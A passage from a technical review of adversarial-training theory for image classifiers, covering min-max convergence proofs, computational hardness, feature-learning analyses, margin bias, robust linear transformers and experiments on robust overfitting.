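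Adding curvature helps. With the payoff ½x² + xy − ½y² and η = 0.5, simultaneous steps move the players from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and then to (−0.5, 0.5), halving the squared distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0) each time. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wang and Chizat that curvature in only some directions is generically enough for convergence if the players start close to an equilibrium.

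The first player also does well if the second switches to its best response before each of the first player's steps. Suppose y must lie between −1 and 1. The best response is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the first player is in effect minimising |x| and ends up within one step of zero. The second player keeps jumping between −1 and 1. Adversarial training resembles this version more than the spiral, because PGD takes several steps before each update of the weights.

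### Hidden convexity

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that training converges to an equilibrium in a class of games between two neural networks. If F and G are the outputs of the two networks on their training inputs, the payoff is

$$\mathcal L(F,G)=I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G).$$

The coupling term I₂ is bilinear, like xy. The terms I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The game is therefore the xy game with added curvature when written in terms of the networks' outputs, but it is neither convex nor concave in the weights, because the outputs depend on the weights in a complicated way. Gidel and colleagues use the same hidden convexity in their limited-capacity theorem to prove that approximate equilibria exist, whereas Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use it to show that gradient steps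 can find one.

Their proof rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A loss f with minimum f\* satisfies it if, for some μ > 0,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,(f-f^*)$$

at every point. The slope can then be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck on a plateau or in a poor local minimum. With a suitable step size, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess loss. The two-sided version of the condition applies this requirement to each player's problem while the other player's weights stay fixed.

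A network with two weights shows how hidden convexity leads to the PL condition, and how it can fail to. Let the output be ab and the loss ½(ab − 1)², which is convex in the output. By the chain rule,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2=(a^2+b^2)\,f .$$

Near a = b = 1, the factor a² + b² is about 2 and training makes fast progress. At a = b = 0.1, the factor is 0.02. At a = b = 0, the gradient is zero even though the loss is ½, so training that starts there makes no progress.

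For larger networks, the square of the Jacobian's smallest singular value replaces a² + b². The Jacobian is the matrix that shows how each output changes with each weight, and its smallest singular value measures how strongly the weights affect the combination of outputs they affect least. If this value approaches zero, the PL condition no longer guarantees useful progress. A good random initialisation doesn't rule this out, since the weights could move to such a point during training.

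### Keeping the weights close to their starting point

If the smallest singular value is σ₀ at the start, and the Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance that the weights move, the singular value stays above σ₀/2 within a distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma_0}{2\beta}.$$

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore need to show that the weights never travel further than R. They use alternating gradient descent-ascent, in which the minimiser takes a gradient step and the maximiser then responds to the new weights. The minimiser's steps are much smaller than the maximiser's. They track a potential that combines the two players' distances from optimal play. While the PL condition holds, this potential shrinks by a constant factor per round and the steps shrink with it, so a geometric series bounds the total distance. If the first step has length 0.1 and each step is at most 0.9 times as long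 as the one before, the weights travel no further than 1.

The steps shrink only while the weights remain in the good region, so the proof must also show that the weights never leave it. It does this by contradiction. Suppose the weights first leave the region at step T. The PL condition held at every earlier step, so the total distance up to T is less than R, and the weights can't have left.

Width makes the series short enough. With suitable random initial weights, a wide network has a large σ₀ and a small starting potential relative to R². Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that this also places the starting point fairly close to an equilibrium. The hidden layer needs a width of order

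$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training inputs, d is the input dimension and μ now measures the strong convexity in the outputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 colour values each, n³/d is about 41 billion hidden units. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so narrower networks may converge too.

The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call this assumption mild, partly because the weights stay in a bounded region. Boundedness alone doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, though. Suppose the payoff is (x − y)², where the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The minimiser wants to match y and the maximiser wants to be as far from x as possible, so one of them can always gain by moving. The assumption is still plausible here because the game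 in the outputs has an equilibrium, and a network wide enough to produce any outputs on its n training inputs can produce the equilibrium outputs.

### The gap between this theorem and adversarial training

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list adversarial training among the applications that motivate their work, but its standard form differs from their game in several ways.

| The theorem's assumptions | Standard adversarial training |
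|---|---|
| Each player trains a fully connected network with one hidden layer | The defender trains a deep network, often convolutional, and the attacker trains nothing |
| The activation functions are twice differentiable | Many networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero |
| Each player has a loss term that is strongly convex in its own outputs | Cross-entropy flattens out as correct predictions become more confident, and the attacker has no term of its own |
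| The players' outputs interact bilinearly | The perturbation passes through the defender's network |
| The players may choose any weights | Each perturbation must stay within the budget |
| The players alternate single gradient steps | The attacker takes several steps from a fresh starting point before each weight update |

Some of these differences may be minor. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect their analysis to extend to ReLU units and regard the architecture as the main gap. The way the players interact is a more serious obstacle for adversarial training. In the theorem, the payoff combines two sets of outputs, each controlled by one player. In adversarial training, it depends on f(x + δ), where f is the defender's network and δ is the attacker's choice. This generally can't be split into separate outputs for each player. A linear classifier comes closest to fitting the theorem,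 since its margin contains the bilinear term $w^\top\delta$.

One way to separate the players is to let the attacker choose a distribution over perturbed images, as in Meunier and colleagues' theorem, and to treat the network's outputs on all those images as the defender's choice. But n must then include every image the attacker might produce. Even if each colour value could move only to the top or bottom of its allowed range, each CIFAR-10 image would have 2³⁰⁷² versions, and the required width grows with the cube of n.

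In a second theorem from the same paper, players choose inputs instead of weights. Two networks have fixed random weights, each player picks the input to one of them, and the payoff is bilinear in the outputs with a penalty on their size. Alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis connect this result to adversarial attacks, but the theorem doesn't describe adversarial training, where both players act on a single network and one of them trains its weights.

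### Wide networks near their initialisation

Two earlier proofs directly address an attacker who perturbs training inputs. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) covers deep ReLU networks, and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Both use the fact that the output of a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near a random initialisation, so a loss that is convex in the output is almost convex in the weights.

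The rest of the argument comes from online learning, in which a learner faces a new loss function at every step. Let $\ell_t(W)$ be the loss of weights W on the perturbed inputs from step t. For convex losses, gradient descent does almost as well on average, after enough steps, as any fixed weights W\* in the region:

$$\frac1T\sum_t \ell_t(W_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t \ell_t(W^*)+\epsilon .$$

The attacker designed the perturbations at step t for the current weights $W_t$, but they are also allowed attacks on W\*. They therefore can't raise the loss of W\* above its worst-case loss $L_*(W^*)$. If $L_A$ is the loss against the attack used in training, it follows that

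$$\frac1T\sum_t L_A(W_t)\;\le\;L_*(W^*)+\epsilon .$$

So at least one of the networks produced during training has a loss against the training attack that is at most slightly above the best worst-case loss available near the initialisation. Both papers use "converges" in this sense. That network need not be the final one, and neither paper shows that the two players reach a Nash equilibrium.

The guarantee is also only as strong as the attack used in training. Gao, Cai and colleagues define an attack in a way that allows it to leave every input unchanged, in which case the theorem bounds only the ordinary training loss. With an exact worst-case attack, the guarantee would cover the true worst case. With PGD, it covers PGD as run in training, and Gao, Cai and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other attacks.

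The width they require grows with the sixteenth power of the depth, so doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. Their proof for deep ReLU networks also needs an extra step that pulls the weights back towards the initialisation after each update. They believe this step is unnecessary in practice, and they prove convergence without it for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations.

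To show that the loss becomes small in absolute terms, both papers must also prove that a robust network exists near the initialisation. In the case where Gao, Cai and colleagues calculate the width explicitly, it grows exponentially with the input dimension. Zhang and colleagues reduce it to a polynomial in the dimension and in $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, where

$$\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho).$$

Here ε is the target loss, δ is the smallest Euclidean distance between any two training inputs, each scaled to length 1, and ρ is the attacker's budget. With δ = 1.22 and ρ = 0.05, the exponent 1/γ is about 0.7. If the closest pair is 0.3 apart, the exponent rises to nearly 17 and the bound becomes extremely large. Because δ is the minimum over all pairs, two near-identical photographs of the same cat weaken the bound even though they share a label.

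These proofs extend linear theory to neural networks in one respect, because the network is effectively a linear model whose features come from its random initial weights. But the network remains non-linear in its input, so there is still no formula for the worst attack. Its features also barely change during training, much as in Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, whose prediction about larger networks failed in practice.

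Both theorems concern the training data only, so they can't explain why Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was much less robust on test images.

### Convex reformulations of small networks

Another approach replaces the non-convex training problem with a convex one. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) does this for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It builds on Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation of ordinary training.

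Each ReLU unit is on for some training inputs and off for the others. For a fixed on-off pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights. A finite dataset allows only finitely many patterns, so each pattern can have its own weight vectors, with linear constraints that force the weights to produce that pattern. The resulting problem is convex, and for a sufficiently wide network it has the same minimum as the original.

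An attacker could change the pattern by perturbing the inputs. Bai and colleagues therefore require each unit to stay on or off for every allowed perturbation of each training input, which means that

$$|x_k^\top v|\;\ge\;\varepsilon\|v\|_1$$

for every training input $x_k$ and every unit with weights v. Under this constraint, the network is linear within the budget around each training input, and the worst-case hinge loss has a formula again:

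$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,x_k^\top u_k+\varepsilon\|u_k\|_1\big).$$

Here $u_k$ is the sum of the weights of all units that are on for input $k$, including their effect on the output. This is the OAT loss with a separate linear classifier for each training input.

Convergence here means that a solver finds the global minimum of the convex problem. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, not just those that PGD finds, but again only for the training inputs. The minimum is an upper bound on the best worst-case loss. The constraint excludes networks whose units switch within the budget, and some of those networks may have a lower worst-case loss.

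That exclusion could matter a lot for images. For a unit with 3,072 random weights from a standard normal distribution and an image whose colour values are all 0.5, $x^\top v$ has a standard deviation of about 28. With an attack budget ε of 8/255, ε‖v‖₁ is about 77, so the attacker can usually switch the unit on or off. A unit with equal positive weights easily meets the constraint on this image, but it is on for every image that isn't completely black, so it contributes only a linear function. The constraint may therefore push the network towards linear behaviour.

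The exact convex problem is also far too large to solve. Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the number of on-off patterns that grows exponentially with the rank of the data. For CIFAR-10 at full rank, the bound has about 5,060 digits, so they sample a subset of the patterns. The extended version, *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), shows that a sample proportional to the number of training inputs is enough to make it unlikely that one more random pattern would lower the loss. This doesn't bound the distance from the exact optimum. The sampled problem still gives a valid upper bound if its constraints cover all perturbations, because leaving out patterns only removes networks from consideration.

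### Computational hardness

All of these proofs rely on special structure. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that for general smooth payoffs, deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard. The paper therefore studies approximate local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. These always exist if δ is small enough relative to ε and the smoothness of the payoff.

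Finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with a known beginning also has an end, but the path may be exponentially long. The class includes computing Nash equilibria in general games, and an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would yield efficient algorithms for all the others. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that an algorithm that uses only payoffs and gradients can need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension. For an approximate local minimum of a single loss, the number grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

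They trace the difference to how the players improve their positions. In minimisation, every improvement lowers the loss, so a path of improvements can never return to its starting point. In a zero-sum game, one player's improvements raise the payoff and the other's lower it, so the path can loop back on itself. The payoff is then of little use for judging how far along the path the players are.

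The 2020 proof requires constraints under which one player's choice limits the other's. Adversarial training has no such constraints, because the perturbation budget doesn't depend on the weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem can be PPAD-hard even for bilinear payoffs if the two players face different constraints, but those constraints still link the players' choices.

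In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without linked constraints, when each player independently chooses numbers between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs used the linked constraints to keep x close to y. The new proof lets x and y differ and uses the distance between them to represent the values in a logic circuit. Any equilibrium either satisfies all the circuit's gates, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or has x close to y in a place where they should differ, which solves another such problem.

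These constraints are much closer to those in adversarial training, where an l-infinity budget confines each perturbation to a cube and one can also bound each weight separately. Bernasconi and Castiglioni conclude that gradient descent-ascent, unlike gradient descent, has no general potential function that measures its progress. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have such a function because they consider only games that satisfy the PL condition.

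### Worst-case hardness and natural data

A hardness theorem shows, assuming the usual complexity conjectures, that no efficient method solves every game in a class. The class here contains all games with smooth, efficiently computable payoffs, including easy ones such as ½x² + xy − ½y². The hard games encode logic circuits, and none of the three hardness papers constructs one from a classifier and a set of images. The theorems therefore don't establish whether adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is hard.

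In the input-choosing games of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, the typical case can differ greatly from the worst case. Gradient descent-ascent can settle at a false solution when the networks are specially constructed, but its alternating version succeeds with high probability on networks with suitable random weights. Neither result settles what happens with real images and trained weights, which are neither adversarial constructions nor independent random numbers.

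The defender may not need a local equilibrium either. In the xy game with a fully responsive opponent, x gets close to zero even though y never settles. Similarly, adversarial training could find a robust network while the perturbations keep changing. The high robust accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured on training images shows that training can succeed in this sense, but it isn't evidence of an equilibrium.

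A proposed solution to a PPAD problem is easy to check, even when finding one is hard. If the payoff is smooth, the gradients at given weights and perturbations show whether either player could gain appreciably from a small move. Checking for a global Nash equilibrium is much harder, because it requires finding each player's best alternative, including the exact worst-case perturbation.

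## Proofs about which features small networks learn

The convergence proofs for neural networks bound the training loss, but a low loss doesn't show which features a network relies on. In the SLAR game, the classifier at equilibrium puts no weight on non-robust features. A few proofs establish a similar but weaker result for small non-linear networks by tracking the weights through training. They show that adversarial training favours robust features, but not that the weight on non-robust features falls to exactly zero.

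### Images made of patches

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study simplified images that consist of patches. Each class y has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$, both vectors of length 1. Every patch of an image from class y contains one of the two, plus noise $\xi_p$:

$$x_p=\alpha\,u_y+\xi_p\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta\,v_y+\xi_p .$$

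The robust feature $u_y$ is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature $v_y$ is weak but appears in most patches, like the texture of the cat's fur. The perturbation budget ε is about the size of the non-robust feature's strength β and much smaller than the robust feature's strength α, so the attacker can cancel $v_y$ but not $u_y$.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network. It has several filters for each class, applies every filter to every patch and adds up the results to get the score for class i:

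$$F_i(X)=\sum_r\sum_p s(w_{i,r}^\top x_p).$$

The activation s is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, grows like $z^3$ for small positive ones and is linear for large ones.

A network can fit these data with either kind of feature. Filters along the $v_i$ can bring the training loss close to zero, but the attacker can then fool the network on almost every input. Filters along the $u_i$ fit the data equally well and withstand the attack, so robustness depends on which filters training produces.

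Li and Li prove that standard gradient descent from random weights finds a network with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Replacing the true class's non-robust feature $v_y$ in the weak patches with that of another class is enough to fool this network. The same perturbation works whatever the network's exact weights are, which might help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. After adversarial training, the network classifies every training input correctly under every allowed perturbation, and its robust error on new inputs approaches zero as the patches get larger.

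### How the attack stops one feature from growing

Let A be a filter's weight on its class's robust feature and B its weight on the non-robust one. Early in standard training, the cubic part of the activation makes them grow as

$$A\leftarrow A+c\,A^2\sum\alpha^3,\qquad B\leftarrow B+c\,B^2\sum\beta^3,$$

where each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature, and c depends on the learning rate. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has α = 2 and fifteen have β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15.

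A weight that grows in proportion to its square grows faster as it gets larger, so a modest advantage becomes decisive. If A and B start out equal and the steps are small, A has grown by a factor of only 15/7, or about 2.1, when B goes to infinity under this formula. In the network, B instead reaches the linear part of the activation. By then the network fits the training data and the gradients have almost vanished, so A stays small.

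In adversarial training, the attacker takes one gradient step on each input before every update of the weights and cuts the perturbation off at ε. This attack is weak at first, because the network barely responds to its input. Both weights start to grow as before, but the attack multiplies the growth of B by a factor of about

$$\Big(1-\min\big\{\varepsilon/\beta,\;\kappa\textstyle\sum B^3\big\}\Big)^3 .$$

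The sum now runs over the filters of the class, and κ is roughly proportional to the attacker's step size. When ΣB³ reaches 1/κ, the perturbation cancels the non-robust feature and B stops growing. The corresponding factor for A never falls below (1 − ε/α)³, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, a robust patch keeps at least 40% of its strength, so A grows at no less than 6.4% of its rate without an attack. Robust accuracy in the simulation stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data and then began to rise.

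B doesn't return to zero, since the attack only removes the benefit of increasing it. Li and Li show in a simplified version without noise that A ends up much larger than B. Their main theorem guarantees high robust accuracy but doesn't bound B.

When B stops growing, the attacker behaves much like the one in the SLAR equilibrium, who shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to bring its average to zero. In the patch model, this happens because the perturbation grows with the weights. Under the worst-case formula for a linear classifier, the attacker uses the full budget however small the weight is, and so reverses the feature. PGD against an l-infinity budget also takes steps of a fixed size, so this part of the mechanism may not apply to it. Li and Li leave attacks with several steps to future work.

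### Comparison with the linear theorem

| | SLAR game | Patch model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust feature | Its class average is at most ε | Its strength is about ε, and robust features are much stronger |
| Relation between features | Independent given the label | Perpendicular, with one feature in each patch |
| Classifier | Linear | Two-layer convolutional network |
| Attack | Exact worst case | One gradient step, cut off at the budget |
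| Defender's update | Complete refit against each attack | One small gradient step against each attack |
| Non-robust weights | Zero at equilibrium | Much smaller than the robust weights |
| Result of training | May never converge | Reaches a robust network |
| Equilibrium | Exists, with a unique classifier | Not part of the analysis |

The non-convergence theorem of Balcan and colleagues applies only to complete refits, which Li and Li don't analyse. The opposite training results are therefore compatible, and alternating best response might still cycle in the patch model.

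Some of the simplifications in the patch model favour robustness. The features are perpendicular to each other and each lies along a single coordinate, so an l-infinity attack can shift a feature by no more than ε. If a feature were instead spread evenly over the 27 colour values of a 3-by-3 patch, an attacker could change all 27 and shift the feature by √27 ε, or about 5.2ε. In the simulation that shift would be 6.2, enough to reverse a "robust" feature of strength 2. The proof also requires a very small learning rate and a large patch dimension, and it covers only two-layer networks.

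Li and Li checked their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using much deeper networks. They made two altered versions of each dataset to represent the two kinds of feature. Each image was replaced with another that produced nearly the same internal representation in an already trained network. They used a network with standard training to make the "non-robust" version and an adversarially trained network to make the "robust" one. They then trained new networks and tracked their accuracy on both versions. Under standard training, the new networks mostly learned to classify the non-robust version. Adversarial training held back this learning and improved accuracy on the robust version.

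This pattern is consistent with the theory, but the test is partly circular. The test defines robust features as whatever an earlier adversarially trained network represents, so it mainly shows that separate training runs learn similar features. It also measures how well a network can use each version of the images, not how much weight the network gives to features that an attacker could cancel.

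### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a different change in the weights. The inputs have the form x = Mz + ξ, where the columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of M are perpendicular features, z gives the strength of each feature, and ξ is noise. Each input contains only about k of the d features. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$, where the coefficients $w^*_j$ are all of similar size.

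A linear classifier has to add up all d features, including those absent from the input. An attacker can therefore reverse its prediction by adding a little of each feature, using a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1/√d. A network with ReLU units can ignore any feature below a threshold, which lets it withstand perturbations of length almost 1/√k. Ignoring constants, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.19 when d = 10,000 and k = 27.

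Standard training comes close to this solution but spoils it slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many hidden units end up with weights of roughly

$$w\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{i\ne j}w^*_i M_i ,$$

up to constants and small powers of d. They call the second part a dense mixture. It builds up because the direction $\sum_i w^*_i M_i$ agrees with the label on average, so every gradient step adds a little of it. In a clean input with few features, the mixture contributes only about k/d, or 0.003 in the example. A vector of length 1 spread over all the features changes it by about k/√d, or 0.27, which is a hundred times as much. The trained network therefore has high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

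Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, starting from the weights found by standard training, removes the mixtures while changing the weights very little. Training this network against a one-step gradient attack makes it robust to every perturbation within the budget. But Mądry and colleagues found that deep networks trained against such an attack can remain vulnerable to PGD.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers cannot be robust on such data, even when the data has no noise and a linear classifier can get every clean input right. They prove the same for polynomials of a fixed degree and for a version of their network linearised around its initial weights. All these models are wrong about half the time or more under an l-infinity attack much weaker than the one the ReLU network withstands.

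Under the SLAR definition, every feature in these data counts as non-robust, but a classifier that ignored them all could only guess. Each feature is absent from most inputs, so its class average is at most of order √k/d, or 0.0005 in the example. This is smaller than the l-infinity budget the trained network can withstand, which is about $k^{-1.75}$, or 0.003. The robust network relies on these features but responds to each one only when it is clearly present.

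The two theories differ on what adversarial training mainly does. In Li and Li's model, it strengthens robust features that standard training neglects. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, standard training has already learned most of each useful feature, and adversarial training cleans it up. To support their account, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34, two deep image classifiers, before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy of ResNet-34 rose from 0% to over 42%, yet most units' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before. But adversarial training started from the weights found by standard training, which may account for some of the similarity. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same network.

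### Margins and the direction of the weights

Proofs about margins assume much less about the data, but they require a classifier that already fits every training example. If the weights of such a classifier have no penalty or bound, scaling them up keeps lowering the cross-entropy. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in the weights, although their direction can still converge.

For linear classifiers trained against an l-infinity attack, Li and colleagues prove that the direction converges to the solution of

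$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,x_i^\top\theta\ge 1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

The attacker's budget must be smaller than the largest l-infinity margin of any linear classifier on the training data. With a larger budget, the attacker can make the data inseparable, and the loss has a finite minimiser that also solves an ordinary training problem with an l1 penalty.

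This limit sometimes agrees with the SLAR equilibrium. Suppose yx = (1, 0.01) for every example and ε = 0.02. The constraint becomes

$$0.98\,\theta_1+0.01\,\theta_2-0.02\,|\theta_2|\ge 1$$

for positive θ₁. Any weight on the second feature makes it harder to satisfy, so the solution has θ₂ = 0. Standard training would converge to the direction (1, 0.01) and keep the non-robust feature.

But the constraints apply to individual examples, whereas the SLAR definition depends on averages. Take two equally common examples with yx = (0.3, 0.5) and yx = (1, −0.5). The second feature averages zero, so it is non-robust in the SLAR sense. With ε = 0.02, the solution is θ = (1.62, 1.14), which still uses the second feature because it helps with the first, harder example. The SLAR theorem excludes this case by assuming that the features are independent given the label.

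*Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lyu and Zhu, 2022) extends the margin results to deep homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network without bias terms is an example. For deep linear networks on separable data, Lyu and Zhu show that the product of the weight matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier for the original data. For non-linear networks trained against one-step attacks or PGD, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on adversarial examples. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal.

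Margin proofs for deep networks apply only late in training. For ordinary training, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) assumes that the loss falls below a threshold at some point. With the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$ averaged over n examples, a threshold of 1/n is enough. A misclassified example adds at least 1/n to the loss, so a network with a lower loss classifies every example correctly. The equivalent condition in adversarial training is that the network classifies every perturbed training example correctly. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues did not meet this condition, and the proof by Gao and colleagues guarantees a low robust training loss only for extremely wide networks.

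Reaching a KKT point doesn't guarantee robustness either. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) describe settings in which every KKT point of the ordinary maximum-margin problem is a non-robust two-layer ReLU network, even though a robust network could fit the same data. This margin is the network's output relative to the size of its weights, and it can be large even when the decision boundary lies close to the data. Lyu and Zhu's version of the problem is more closely tied to robustness because it uses perturbed inputs, but it includes only the perturbations that the training attack finds.

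### A two-unit network and a linear transformer

Even when the weights do converge to a robust solution, they may take a very long time. In March 2026, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU units and two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The output is

$$\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2),$$

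and the most robust decision boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from both points.

They study ordinary gradient descent with the exponential loss, starting from weights that already classify both points correctly. Each unit soon becomes active on only one of the points, and the boundary then lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows only as fast as ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary therefore approaches zero at a rate of 1/ln t for almost every starting point. In over 10% of the successful simulation runs, the numerator ended up at 1 or more. In those runs, the denominator must reach at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

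Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. That is true for reaching the exact optimum, but a good approximation can come much sooner. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the denominator is at least about 11 after a million steps, so the distance to the nearer point is around 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

The theorem doesn't cover adversarial training, which can converge faster, at least for linear classifiers. Li and colleagues prove a 1/√T rate for Euclidean attacks, but their proof requires an attack budget very close to the largest possible margin, and the budget must get closer as the planned number of steps, T, increases. For attacks in other norms with a fixed budget, their bound also shrinks only as 1/log t.

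*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) gives a proof for a more modern architecture, the transformer, which is the kind of network behind large language models. The proof covers a simplified version with linear attention. The model receives N clean, labelled examples of a new task and a perturbed input to classify, and its weights stay fixed. Each task has two Gaussian classes with opposite centres, randomly rotated. The perturbation has limited Euclidean length.

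If μ is the centre of class +1 before the rotation and Σ is the covariance, the most robust classifier for a task has weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where τ is zero without an attack and rises with the budget. Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer that minimises the adversarial training loss comes close to the error of this classifier on new tasks. The excess error is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks. Standard training leaves a constant gap even with unlimited data, unless the problem is so simple that one layer would be enough.

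The optimal weights also show how much the SLAR conclusion depends on the choice of norm. Suppose two independent features have averages of 1 and 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10, so the weak but reliable feature gets ten times the weight of the other. With a Euclidean budget of 0.51, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.099. The weak feature's weight shrinks but stays above zero, even though its average is well below the budget. The linear theory gives zero weights because an l-infinity budget introduces the l1 norm, which has a kink where a feature's weight is zero. The Euclidean norm has no such kink as long as another feature has some weight.

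The required depth depends on the covariance. One layer can produce weights proportional to μ, and each further layer can add the next term in the sequence Σμ, Σ²μ, and so on. r layers are enough if the features are independent, all have nonzero averages, and their variances take r different values. In simulations with r = 10, a ten-layer model trained adversarially essentially matched the optimal robust error, and a two-layer model came close.

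This transformer is deep, but it is still a linear classifier of the input under attack. The labelled examples determine the classifier's weights, and the attention mask prevents the perturbed input from affecting how the model processes those examples, so there is again a formula for the worst attack.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual softmax attention on two-class image tasks, and tested them on classes absent from the training data. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet and from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256. Clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. These results suggest that robustness can carry over to new tasks in softmax transformers too, but the theory doesn't explain how training achieves it. Even for linear transformers, the main theorem assumes that training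 finds a global minimum. Kumano proves convergence only for two layers, with a continuous-time version of gradient descent that adjusts a single weight matrix.

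## Experiments on deep image classifiers

In the SLAR game, both players know the true data distribution, so the classifier can't overfit a training set. Deep networks train on a fixed set of images, and long adversarial training can make them less robust. Researchers disagree about how much the contest between attacker and defender contributes to this.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout training. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Robust accuracy against ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept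 falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Robust accuracy at the peak | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping adversarial training when robust accuracy peaks avoids the later decline, and 1,000 held-out training images are enough to find the peak. Plain PGD training stopped early did as well as TRADES and other newer methods, so part of the apparent progress up to 2020 came from differences in when researchers stopped training.

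Most other remedies helped less. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline in accuracy more gradual but did not prevent it. Larger networks reached a higher peak accuracy, but it still declined afterward. Penalties on the weights and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. The exception was adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised a small residual network's peak accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%. Its accuracy late in training varied widely from epoch to epoch, but Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting.

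### What happens when the learning rate falls

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, tested the role of the learning rate by training a residual network on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, robust accuracy stayed roughly level on both training and test images. When they cut the rate to 0.01 and later 0.001, robust accuracy rose to 94.67% on training images but fell on test images. When they made the cut at a different epoch, the fall shifted accordingly, and larger cuts produced larger falls.

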